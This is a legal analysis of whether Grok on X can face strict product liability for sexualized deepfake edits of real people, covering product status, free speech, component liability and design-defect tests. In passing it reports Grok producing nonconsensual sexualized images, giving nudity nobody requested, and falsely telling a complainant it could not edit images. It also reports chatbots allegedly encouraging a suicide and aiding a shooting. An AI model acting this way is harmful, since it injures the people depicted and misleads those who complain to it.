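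In their January 15 complaint, St. Clair's lawyers were among the first to call Grok a defective product. In *Defective by Design?*, Baldocchi describes this as a possible new way to hold the companies liable, since courts have usually limited deepfake claims to those against the individuals who made the pictures.

### Product or service

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if people obtain and use them in much the same way as physical goods. Services do not count, even when a company sells them.

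Grok isn't tangible, so plaintiffs have to rely on the comparison with physical goods. The most detailed judicial treatment of that comparison is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's November 2023 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order concerns lawsuits over children's addiction to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The platforms argued that they were communication services, and the judge noted that earlier courts had called such apps services with hardly any explanation. The families argued that the apps were tangible because they make phones vibrate and because downloading an app is like buying a storage container. She rejected both of the families' arguments, and she dismissed the claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible products. A nationwide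 class suing over Grok could lose its Ohio members for the same reason.

She then considered the disputed features one at a time instead of asking whether a whole platform is a product. For each, she asked whether it resembled part of a physical product and whether the families were objecting to its design or to content. All the features she examined passed. The last column below lists a suggested closest counterpart in Grok for each feature. No court is known to have made this comparison.

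| Feature | Why the claim could proceed | Closest counterpart in Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and parental controls | They resemble child locks on medicine bottles and televisions | Limits on who may request an edit |
| Difficult account deletion | Users do it themselves, without the company's staff | No way to opt out of edits |
| Filters that alter a person's appearance | The filter is a tool, separate from the picture | Editing a photograph on request |
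| No label on edited pictures | The labeling tool is separate from the label | No mark showing that a picture is fake |
| No way to report child abuse material without logging in | This is a matter of interface and system architecture | No way for Grok to delete its own posts |

The ruling on filters helps the plaintiffs most. The platforms had called their filters "tools", and the judge took this as an admission that a filter differs from the pictures people make with it. She let the claims go ahead even though the alleged harm, poor body image, came from looking at the pictures.

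The ruling has limits. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was deciding a motion to dismiss, mostly under New York and Georgia law, and had already excluded the features she thought Section 230 or the First Amendment protected. The San José cases against xAI are in the same federal district, but one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

In their strict-liability claim, Berger Montague's lawyers allege that Grok had four defects: it lacked safeguards to ensure consent, made the deepfakes, published them, and could not delete them when the depicted person asked. The complaint about publishing fits the judge's approach best, because Grok posted its pictures automatically, whatever they showed. The lawyers weaken that advantage by proposing that xAI should have stopped Grok from publicly posting deepfakes. That would require Grok to judge what each picture showed, whereas returning every picture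 privately would not.

xAI could still say that Grok makes a custom picture for each person, as a portrait painter does, and that painting portraits is a service. The Restatement does treat custom software as a service. But millions of people use the same Grok, and no xAI employee works on their requests. Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on a similar fact when she found that account deletion was not a service.

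California courts have not settled the question. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that they should extend product liability to platform features, which implies that they have not clearly done so. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but plaintiffs can prove negligence without showing that a product was involved. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court has grouped twelve cases over psychological harm from ChatGPT. If that court rules on whether ChatGPT is a product, its ruling would be the closest precedent yet.

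### Product or speech

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts fell severely ill after eating wild mushrooms that a reference book had led them to think were safe. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and lost. The federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that a physical book is a product but its contents are not, so a reader could sue over a binding that cut their hand but not over bad advice in the text. In 2002 another appeals court applied this reasoning to video games, films and websites, in a case brought by the parents of students whom a 14-year-old had shot at school.

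The judges in *Winter* suggested that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". That is little help to the people suing xAI, because their main complaint is that Grok did what xAI designed it to do.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on AI. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had allegedly fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and taken its replies as encouragement to kill himself. The company's lawyers argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

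In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But she held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects, such as missing age checks, and not from the ideas expressed in it. Applied to Grok, this reasoning would rule out a claim that a sexualized picture is itself a defective product, but could allow one about how Grok makes and publishes pictures.

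Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticized X's choice of Texas courts, thinks the distinction makes no sense. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), he argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to the claim that Grok was too willing to sexualize people, because that claim is hard to explain without describing the pictures. It works less well against the claim about automatic posting, which can be explained without mentioning the pictures.

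The harm still comes from the pictures, though. xAI could cite a 2022 ruling in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a product claim against Netflix over a girl's suicide, because the claim depended on the show Netflix had recommended to her. The plaintiffs' best answer is the same judge's later ruling on filters.

*Garcia* ended without a trial or an appeal. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on January 7, 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* adds that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Judge Conway's order may persuade other judges, but they don't have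 to follow it.

### The First Amendment defense

Even if Grok is a product, xAI can argue that the First Amendment limits what a court may do about it. Pictures are a form of expression, and a court order to pay damages for them uses government power against that expression. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argued for protecting AI output in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted in *Garcia*. Heavy liability could also make developers refuse harmless requests. A model that rejected every picture of a real person in a swimsuit would also reject an obvious caricature of a politician in one, which the First Amendment would normally protect.

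Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman replies that strings of words are plainly speech and that the real uncertainty is who is speaking.

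Goldman also suggests that the company may have avoided calling itself the speaker because that would have made it harder to deny being the publisher in a defamation suit. xAI has a bigger problem, because the San José plaintiffs are already suing it for defamation. If xAI called the pictures its own expression, it would also undercut any claim to Section 230 immunity, which covers content from someone else. It would probably prefer to say that the requesters are the speakers and Grok is their tool, but the plaintiffs could then reply that they are suing over the tool.

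Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project argued that a chatbot's output lacks the human intention that expression requires. They cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the First Amendment covers everything an algorithm produces. This argument is weaker for an image generator, because the requester intended to produce a picture of that woman in a bikini and used Grok to do it.

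Garcia's other reply suits the Grok cases better. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that missing age checks and filters are not speech, and that a court should apply at most intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a rule if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A duty to show requesters each picture before publishing it would have a good chance of surviving, since it would apply to every picture and leave people free to post what they liked. Courts usually apply a much stricter standard to rules that depend on what a picture shows, such as a duty to refuse sexualized pictures.

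The stricter standard does not apply to speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. Three categories matter for Grok:

- **Sexual images of real children.** The Supreme Court has refused to protect these since 1982. In 2002 it protected wholly computer-generated images that involve no real child, but the case did not cover altered photographs of identifiable children, and several appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect those. A swimsuit edit of a child might still fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.
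- **Obscenity.** The material has to show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. Some of Grok's pictures might qualify, but an adult in a bikini would not.
- **Defamation.** A realistic fake can convey a false and damaging claim about someone. The South Carolina plaintiff says that nothing on her picture showed it was fake, and that she feared people would think she had taken it herself. People who saw it beneath the request in the thread probably knew better, but people who saw a saved copy might not.

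Many of the pictures of adults probably fall into none of these categories, and for those the plaintiffs would have to show that protecting privacy justifies the restriction. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota accepted that reasoning when they upheld laws against sharing real nude pictures without consent. The argument may be weaker for fakes, which reveal nothing private about a person's body, although they can humiliate them just as much.

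A federal court in Florida may rule on AI and the First Amendment before any judge reaches the issue for Grok. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, and the widow has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company.

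### The model as a component

In a coupled system, one company may supply the model and another the platform. Under Section 5 of the third Restatement's volume on products, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product in two cases. In the first, the part itself is defective and causes the harm. In the second, the maker participates substantially in building the part into the product, and this makes the product defective and causes the harm. A company that sells an ordinary switch is therefore not liable for every badly designed machine that contains one.

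Judge Conway applied this rule to Google. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model behind Character.AI, contributed technology to the app, helped integrate its models and provided cloud computing. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that these allegations were enough for Google to face a claim as a component manufacturer. Goldman worries that any developer who lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they make. If courts take "substantially" seriously, the rule doesn't go that far, because selling access to a model is not the same as helping to design the customer's app.

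Suppose X had licensed an image model from an unrelated developer and decided on its own to publish every result. The developer could argue that its model posted nothing and that X created the danger by connecting it to a public account. A plaintiff suing the developer would have to show that the model itself was defective, perhaps because it produced images in response to abusive requests, or that the developer helped build the connection. X, as the seller of the finished product, would be responsible for the whole design, including a defective model.

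xAI can't use most of this argument because it already owned X Corp. when the images appeared. Its own staff also allegedly managed the integration. If so, xAI participated substantially and can hardly claim to have been surprised by what X did. The plaintiffs may not need the component rule, since they can describe Grok on X as a single product that xAI designed. They would still have to prove what xAI itself did.

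The component rule could matter more in the Tennessee case, where the teenagers allege that a separate phone app relied on models from xAI and Stability AI. If the app sent its requests to xAI's servers, xAI at least had a continuing role in making each picture. Stability AI has a better defense if the app's makers downloaded its model, because it probably took no part in designing the app. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the model was defective when Stability AI released it.

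### Bystanders and emotional harm

Never having used Grok shouldn't prevent a depicted person from bringing a product claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car allegedly lost its drive shaft, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car. California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer in strict liability. It thought that bystanders might deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a different one. In *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), New York's highest court also allowed bystanders to sue without proving negligence. Three years later it held that a manufacturer must design its product with care for the safety of "anyone who is likely to be exposed to the danger".

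This reasoning applies well to the people depicted. They can't inspect Grok or choose a safer model for the requester, and anyone who built a tool for editing strangers' photographs could foresee harm to those strangers.

The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. The second Restatement imposes strict liability for physical harm to people or their property, and the third refers to "harm to persons or property". Courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for distress without physical injury, or for lost earnings that don't result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to their property.

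The South Carolina plaintiff alleges that the picture stayed up for three days, that more than a hundred people viewed it, and that she lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with it. She also describes panic, embarrassment and fear for her job. Her lawyers say the defect caused lost time, damage to reputation, emotional distress, harassment and loss of privacy. A court could find Grok's design defective and still decide that strict liability doesn't compensate any of these harms.

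The families in the social media cases alleged physical and emotional effects, including self-harm, and Garcia's son died. Some people depicted in the images may be able to prove a physical illness or self-harm, but relying on those injuries would make a class action harder because each person's medical history would differ.

Other claims in the San José case fit the harm better. Defamation compensates people for damage to reputation, and privacy claims cover the use of someone's likeness. California's right-of-publicity statute provides at least $750 even if the plaintiff can't prove a larger loss, but she has to show that xAI knowingly used her likeness to advertise or sell something. The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct. Judge Conway dismissed that claim in *Garcia*, partly because the conduct was directed at the son and not at the mother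 who was suing. People whose pictures Grok altered don't have that problem, because the images depict them.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle by statute whether AI is a product, as a new European directive does for software. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either chamber had passed it.

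Representative Lori Trahan's more recent CLAIM Act proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which could help depicted people who never used Grok. Another recent bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), so it would not help with images.

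A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care could help depicted people. But strict product liability comes from state law, so they could lose some of their claims if the final wording covered ordinary tort suits as well as AI-specific statutes.

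## Would the design fail the consumer-expectation test?

If a court accepts that Grok on X is a product, a depicted person still has to prove that its design was defective. The consumer-expectation test, the older way to do that, appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to propose a safer product or pay engineers to explain one. But the test is an awkward fit for Grok because the person who used it got what they asked for, and the depicted person was the one unpleasantly surprised.

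### The rule and California's version of it

The test began with section 402A of the second Restatement, which makes a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" (quoted in Cantu, *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*). Under comment i, an official note to the section, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than the ordinary buyer would expect, given what people generally know about it. Good whiskey passes the test because everyone knows it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous contaminant fails.

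That rule protected sellers whose products were notoriously dangerous, and California's judges rejected it. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a worker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped off and a falling piece hit him. The trial judge told jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they sided with the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment and gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or rely on the risk-utility test.

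In California, a product that is less safe than consumers expect is defective. A product that meets their expectations can still fail the other test, because consumers often don't know how safe a product could be. The judges traced the consumer-expectation test to warranty law, under which a company that puts a product on the market implies that it will do its job safely.

xAI blames requesters who broke its terms of service, but breaking the terms doesn't put a use outside the test if the company could foresee it. California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2003), covers a product "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. By December 2025, xAI could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable, since Maiberg had described it in May.

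### Can jurors judge Grok from everyday experience?

The California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) narrowed the consumer-expectation test. In a collision, a front wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and smashed the floor into her ankles. The court let her $1.65 million jury award stand but held that the trial judge should not have offered jurors the test, because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular crash. Jurors may use it only if everyday experience lets them conclude that the design was not minimally safe. The court's examples included a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight.

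Plaintiffs who qualify for this test gain a large advantage, because the manufacturer can't respond with expert evidence about the design's risks and benefits. For example, xAI couldn't defend Grok's public replies by calling experts to explain how useful the replies are for checking facts.

Whether jurors can apply the consumer-expectation test to Grok depends on how plaintiffs describe the defect. If plaintiffs say Grok's filters were too weak, jurors would have to know how well filters can work and how many harmless requests a stricter one would block, which most people don't. If plaintiffs say the platform's own account undressed a woman in a photograph she had posted and published the result under her post, jurors would need much less expert help.

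Even the second version could fail. In the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a mother left the key fob in her new Model X with the doors open. Her two-year-old climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She relied only on consumer expectations and lost without the jury deciding the case. The court accepted that people may well expect toddlers to be unable to drive cars. But it reasoned that nearly every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective. It also considered this an unusual misuse, about which drivers had no shared assumptions.

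The January counts show that misuse of Grok was common, so on this point the people suing xAI have a stronger case than the mother in *Harcourt* did.

Another part of the ruling is harder for people suing over Grok's images. The Model X had no start button, and the mother testified that she expected one, but the judges noted that she had not described it as a safety measure. Grok's replies on X also lacked a familiar control, the button a person presses to post a picture after looking at it. Jurors know that button as well as they know the grab bars on a bus. A bus passenger who was thrown from her seat sued because it had no bar within reach, and in 1982 the state's Supreme Court let her take the case to a jury with photographs of the bus and no expert. But people probably think of the post button as a way to control their own posts, not as protection for the stranger in the picture.

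xAI could also argue that image generators are too new for ordinary people to have settled expectations about them. The California Court of Appeal listed cases in which judges accepted the test for air bags, by then commonplace, and rejected it for a rare side effect of a drug. Posting a photograph is commonplace, while the workings of an image model are closer to the drug. A judge who followed these cases would be more likely to allow the test for a claim about automatic posting than for one about filters.

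xAI's lawyers can cite *Harcourt* because the court agreed to publish it. Axelrad (2026), in *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation*, explains that the opinion was at first uncitable and that his law firm and the Product Liability Advisory Council asked for publication. The same council had urged the judges in *Soule* to decide every design case by weighing risks.

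### Whose expectations count?

Comment i refers to the consumer who "purchases" the product, and the judges in *Soule* wrote of its "ordinary consumers". California lets bystanders sue, but that does not settle whether jurors should measure the product against a bystander's expectations. The distinction seldom matters with cars, because the driver and the people in the oncoming car both expect the drive shaft to stay attached. It matters more with Grok, because the person who requested the picture wanted it and the woman in it did not.

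xAI can say that a kitchen knife cuts whoever its owner stabs, and nobody calls the knife defective. In the same way, ordinary consumers expect an image editor to make the edit they request.

One answer is that the test concerns what a reasonable consumer would expect, not what the particular user expected. Most people tag Grok for information, and many would probably expect it to refuse to undress a stranger, as several rival chatbots do. Some requesters also got more than they asked for. Berger Montague's lawyers allege in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* that "spicy" mode almost always produced a topless woman, even when nobody had requested nudity. They cite a reporter who asked for Taylor Swift and received topless videos, though she was using Grok Imagine, not Grok's public replies.

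The depicted person is often a consumer too. The woman in South Carolina had an X account and posted her own photograph there. If the product is Grok on X as a whole, people who post pictures are among its ordinary users, and hardly any of them would expect the service to alter and republish a photograph in this way. Plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge to define the product that broadly, which may be harder in San José, where they sued xAI but not X Corp.

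Someone who never joined X has a weaker argument. She could cite the 1982 bus case, which described the test as protecting the expectations of "the general public as represented by the ordinary consumer". If a court rejected that reading, X's customers would get more protection than strangers, an odd result in California, whose Supreme Court has suggested that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers.

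### Does common knowledge defeat the claim?

The woman in South Carolina posted her photograph on January 2, two days after Musk's bikini picture and at the height of the trend. xAI could argue that by then X's users knew what might happen. That would be a strong defense under comment i, which does not treat a product as unreasonably dangerous because of a danger everyone knows about, such as the alcohol in whiskey.

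The evidence is mixed on whether Grok's ability to edit people's photographs was common knowledge. She alleges that when she complained to Grok, it replied that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't generate or edit images at all. Many other people had posted their photographs years before Grok could edit anything, and X's "edit image" button worked on those too.

In California, a product can be defective even if its danger is obvious. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court cited an earlier case about a power mower that could be defective although anyone could see its unguarded hole. But an obvious danger probably defeats a claim under the consumer-expectation test, since people expect dangers they can see. The plaintiff would then have to rely on the risk-utility test.

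There is also a good reason not to apply the whiskey rule to depicted people. A drinker who knows the danger can choose not to drink, but a woman who knows what Grok does can't protect herself just by no longer posting photographs, because someone else can upload one of her. Judges could account for this under *Soule*, which protects "legitimate" assumptions about safety. A company shouldn't be able to make an assumption illegitimate by repeatedly violating it.

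### What the companies told people to expect

xAI sold Grok as less restrained than its rivals. At launch in 2023 it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and Berger Montague's lawyers quote an xAI employee's comment in August 2025 that spicy mode "can do nudity". xAI could use this marketing to show that nobody should have expected a prudish chatbot.

An offer of adult content is a poor warning to depicted people. Customers learn from it what they can make, but a reader wouldn't learn that strangers could use her photographs or that the results would appear in public. Relying on it could also backfire, because xAI would be telling jurors that it had advertised the ability that caused the harm.

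In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*, the city's lawyers quote other statements to argue the opposite, that residents reasonably expected not to encounter such images because the companies presented X and Grok as safe and governed by rules. X allowed only "consensually produced and distributed adult nudity", and in January 2024 its chief executive assured the US Senate that its ban on nonconsensual nudity covered faces digitally placed on nude bodies. From January 2025, xAI's own policy banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. The case is about deception, but a plaintiff in a product-liability case could use the same evidence.

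These rules best support the claim for the most explicit pictures. A bikini edit is sexualized, but an ordinary reader might not think a ban on nudity or pornography covers it.

The most specific assurance quoted in the complaint, and the least reliable, is that spicy mode does not accept photographs of real people. The lawyers attribute it to the companies, but it comes from a page on a website outside xAI's own domain. Unless the city can show that xAI ran or approved the page, the quotation is not evidence of what xAI promised.

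Baltimore's lawyers also treat a January 2 post from Grok's account, which referred to "lapses in safeguards", as an admission by the companies. If a person at xAI wrote the post, it would suggest that the company itself thought Grok had fallen short of what people could expect. If Grok generated it, xAI can argue that the post was no more reliable than Grok's denial to the woman in South Carolina.

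### The answer changes from state to state

Plaintiffs may not get to use the test. The American Law Institute replaced section 402A with its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which treats consumer expectations as only one consideration in judging a design. The judges in *Soule* noted that Texas and Michigan had rejected the test. X's terms send its users' lawsuits to Texas, and if a court applied Texas law to those users, they would have to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

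New York combines the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests. Baldocchi quotes its highest court, which defines a defective product as one in a condition "not reasonably contemplated by the ultimate consumer" and whose usefulness does not outweigh its danger. St. Clair would therefore face both tests if New York law governed her case. Arizona's courts also consider both. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Arizona Supreme Court Reaffirms Two-Part Framework for Strict Product Liability* describes a July 2026 ruling that a plaintiff must first prove a defective condition and then show that it made the product unreasonably dangerous, with both tests informing the second step.

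These differences may explain why the design-defect claim in the San José class action does not mention consumer expectations. Berger Montague's lawyers want California law to apply nationwide, with South Carolina law as a fallback for people in that state, and South Carolina's courts use only the risk-utility test for designs. The complaint instead compares Grok's risks with its benefits, although, because of a drafting error, it literally alleges that the benefits are greater. The lawyers could still add the consumer-expectation theory. The mother in *Harcourt* lost partly because her lawyers had given up the alternative, so arguing both is safer in California.

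### The European test

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and removes several of these obstacles. It defines software as a product, even when it is supplied free. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A European court would therefore have little reason to repeat the American argument over whether Grok is a product or a service.

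Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The wording refers to a person, not to a buyer or user, and under the preamble, courts should ask what the public at large may expect. That public includes a woman who has never used X. The word "entitled" also makes it harder for a company to defend itself by showing that everyone knew its product was dangerous.

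Courts have to consider all the circumstances. Several of the listed factors would matter for a coupled system:

- how the company presented the product, which would bring in both the "spicy" marketing and the safety policies
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, such as a public feed connected to an image model
- the state of the product when it left the manufacturer's control, which for a model running on the developer's own servers may be long after release
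- any recall or other safety intervention by a regulator or the company

A later restriction like xAI's in January could therefore count as evidence. It wouldn't be enough alone, because a company's later release of a better product does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

It covers a narrower range of damage. A person can claim for death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Humiliation, lost privacy and a damaged reputation do not qualify unless they lead to one of these. A depicted person who developed diagnosed depression could claim for it and for any resulting loss of earnings. The panic and embarrassment that the woman in South Carolina describes would probably not be enough without a diagnosis. The data category would not help her much either, since Grok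 altered a copy and left her original photograph intact.

The rules on evidence would help claimants more. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The malfunction rule fits Grok badly because Grok did what the requester wanted. A better fit is the rule that the court presumes a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

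A company can't use its terms of service to limit this liability, and the requester's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the company owes. xAI also couldn't avoid liability by arguing that a later update introduced the defect, as long as it controlled the software.

In May the European Union corrected the directive's text to make clear that the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Grok and X were available in Europe long before then, so claims over the images from January 2026 fall under the older law. A claimant harmed by a new version of Grok could argue that it is a new product, and courts will have to decide how much an update has to change before that is true. They can start from the directive's definition of a "substantial modification", which is a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker's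 original risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a hazard.

One private party also ordinarily can't sue another under a directive until their country has written it into national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline for doing so as December 9, 2026. In a country that misses it, a claimant would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Governments generally can't make the rules stricter or looser, but compensation for pain and suffering will still vary because the directive leaves it to national law.

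## Would the design fail the risk-utility test?

Most American states judge product designs by some form of the risk-utility test. Jurors weigh the harm a safer design would have prevented against that design's drawbacks. For Grok's public images, the result depends on which safer design the plaintiff proposes. It also depends on who has to prove the numbers, since hardly anyone outside xAI knows them.

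### How courts weigh a precaution

The best-known version of this weighing comes from a negligence case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L).

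Suppose a $500 repair would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so the company should make the repair. If the repair only halved the chance, it would prevent $500 of expected loss, which equals its cost.

In 1973 the law professor John Wade listed seven factors for weighing a product's risks against its utility. *Voss v. Black & Decker Manufacturing Co* (1983), a ruling by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, gives an adapted version of the list. The right-hand column suggests how each factor might apply to Grok.

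| Factor in *Voss* | Grok's public image replies |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the public and the user | People enjoy sharing edits, and others in the thread can see them |
| Likelihood of injury | About 3% of image conversations in early 2026, after X's restrictions; probably far more in early January |
| Availability of a safer design | A stricter model, or pictures that go only to the requester |
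| Possibility of a safer product that still works at a reasonable price | The main dispute |
| Plaintiff's ability to avoid injury by using the product carefully | Almost none, because someone else makes the request |
| Plaintiff's awareness of the danger | Low for most people, higher for those who posted photographs during the trend |
| Manufacturer's ability to spread the cost | X already sells subscriptions, from $8 a month |

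The fifth and sixth factors strongly favor a depicted person who never used Grok, but later New York rulings word the sixth differently. One published by the New York Courts refers to the awareness of "the injured user", so xAI could argue that the factor does not apply to a case brought by a bystander.

In *Voss*, a man was cutting boards when his circular saw hit a knot, jumped into the air and came down on his hand. The guard left 53 degrees of the blade exposed, although the safety standard allowed only 45. The jury found that the manufacturer had not been negligent, but the judges ordered a new trial on strict liability because a product can be unsafe even if its maker behaved reasonably.

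Under section 2(b) of the third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe". So a plaintiff normally needs to identify such an alternative.

### Who has to prove what

California's version favors plaintiffs the most. Under the second test in *Barker*, the plaintiff has to show only that the design caused the injury. The company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

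The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers because they know most about the cost and feasibility of other designs. That reasoning fits Grok well, because xAI has the records of what people requested, what Grok refused and how many pictures it posted, while outsiders can see only the public replies. Since the company carries the burden, it also loses if the jury is undecided.

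In New York, the plaintiff has to present evidence of a substantial likelihood of harm and of a feasible safer design. The company can answer that it had already reduced the risks as far as it could at acceptable cost while keeping the product useful. New York's definition of a defect also mentions what consumers contemplate, but risk-utility and consumer expectations mostly apply to different claims. According to a dissenting opinion in *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), the majority used risk and utility for strict liability and consumer expectations for implied warranty. Weighing risk against utility would therefore probably matter most for St. Clair's product claim.

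A second New York case bears on xAI's complaint that users worked around its safeguards. In *Hoover v. New Holland North America, Inc.* (2014), a farmer removed a broken plastic shield from a post hole digger. A 16-year-old girl's jacket later caught in the unshielded shaft, and she lost her arm. The jury awarded about $8.8 million, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

New York doesn't require manufacturers to design products that nobody can abuse. But removing a safety device doesn't defeat a claim that the device was badly designed. There was evidence that the shield could hit the ground in ordinary use and that nobody had tested whether it would survive. If users could get past Grok's filter with ordinary rewording, a plaintiff could compare the filter to that shield. If they needed elaborate tricks, xAI would have the better argument.

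South Carolina is the hardest of the three for plaintiffs. In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co* (2010), its Supreme Court considered a Bronco II that had rolled over and thrown out a passenger. Ford's engineers had wanted a different suspension that would have lowered the vehicle's center of gravity, but the company's marketing executives preferred the one Ford advertised on its larger trucks. A former vice president testified that the engineers' choice was also the best on cost. The court found this was enough evidence for a jury but ordered a new trial, partly because jurors had seen too much evidence dating from after the truck was made.

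*Branham* requires a plaintiff to present a specific alternative and address its cost, safety and functionality. Berger Montague's lawyers allege that "cost-effective, reasonably feasible" alternatives existed for Grok, but they give no figures. That may be enough for a complaint, but at trial they would need experts, and preferably xAI's own documents. The requirement is demanding but can be met. In *Riley v. Ford Motor*, South Carolina judges left a verdict against Ford in place even though the company argued that the plaintiff had not proved an alternative.

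| | California | New York | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to prove the balance** | The company, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm | The plaintiff | The plaintiff |
| **Does the plaintiff need a safer design?** | No, but jurors may consider one | Yes | Yes, with its cost and effect on function |
| **Which knowledge counts** | Jurors may use hindsight | Jurors assume the danger was known, and judge by the technology of the time | What the company knew or could reasonably have learned by the time of distribution |

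If nobody can show how many legitimate pictures a better filter would have blocked, that lack of evidence would hurt xAI in California but the plaintiff in South Carolina.

### Which two designs to compare

Each side can make the risk-utility test look easy by choosing the wrong comparison. Berger Montague's lawyers list, as a question for the whole class, whether the benefits of "designing Grok to undress women" outweighed the risk. Hardly any juror would side with xAI on that question. xAI could instead weigh everything Grok does for its users against a small share of abusive requests.

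The judges in *Branham* avoided both mistakes by adopting law professor David Owen's approach. Owen proposes looking only at the change the plaintiff wants and asking whether the safety gained would have been worth the added expense and any loss of usefulness or safety. The benefits Grok would keep after the change are not counted.

Plaintiffs could propose making the model refuse more requests. This would help everywhere people use the model, including the standalone app, but the model would also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. Plaintiffs could also propose changing the posting step so that Grok returns each picture to the requester, who then decides whether to publish it. This wouldn't block any harmless pictures, but requesters would have to do a little more, and an abusive requester would still have the image.

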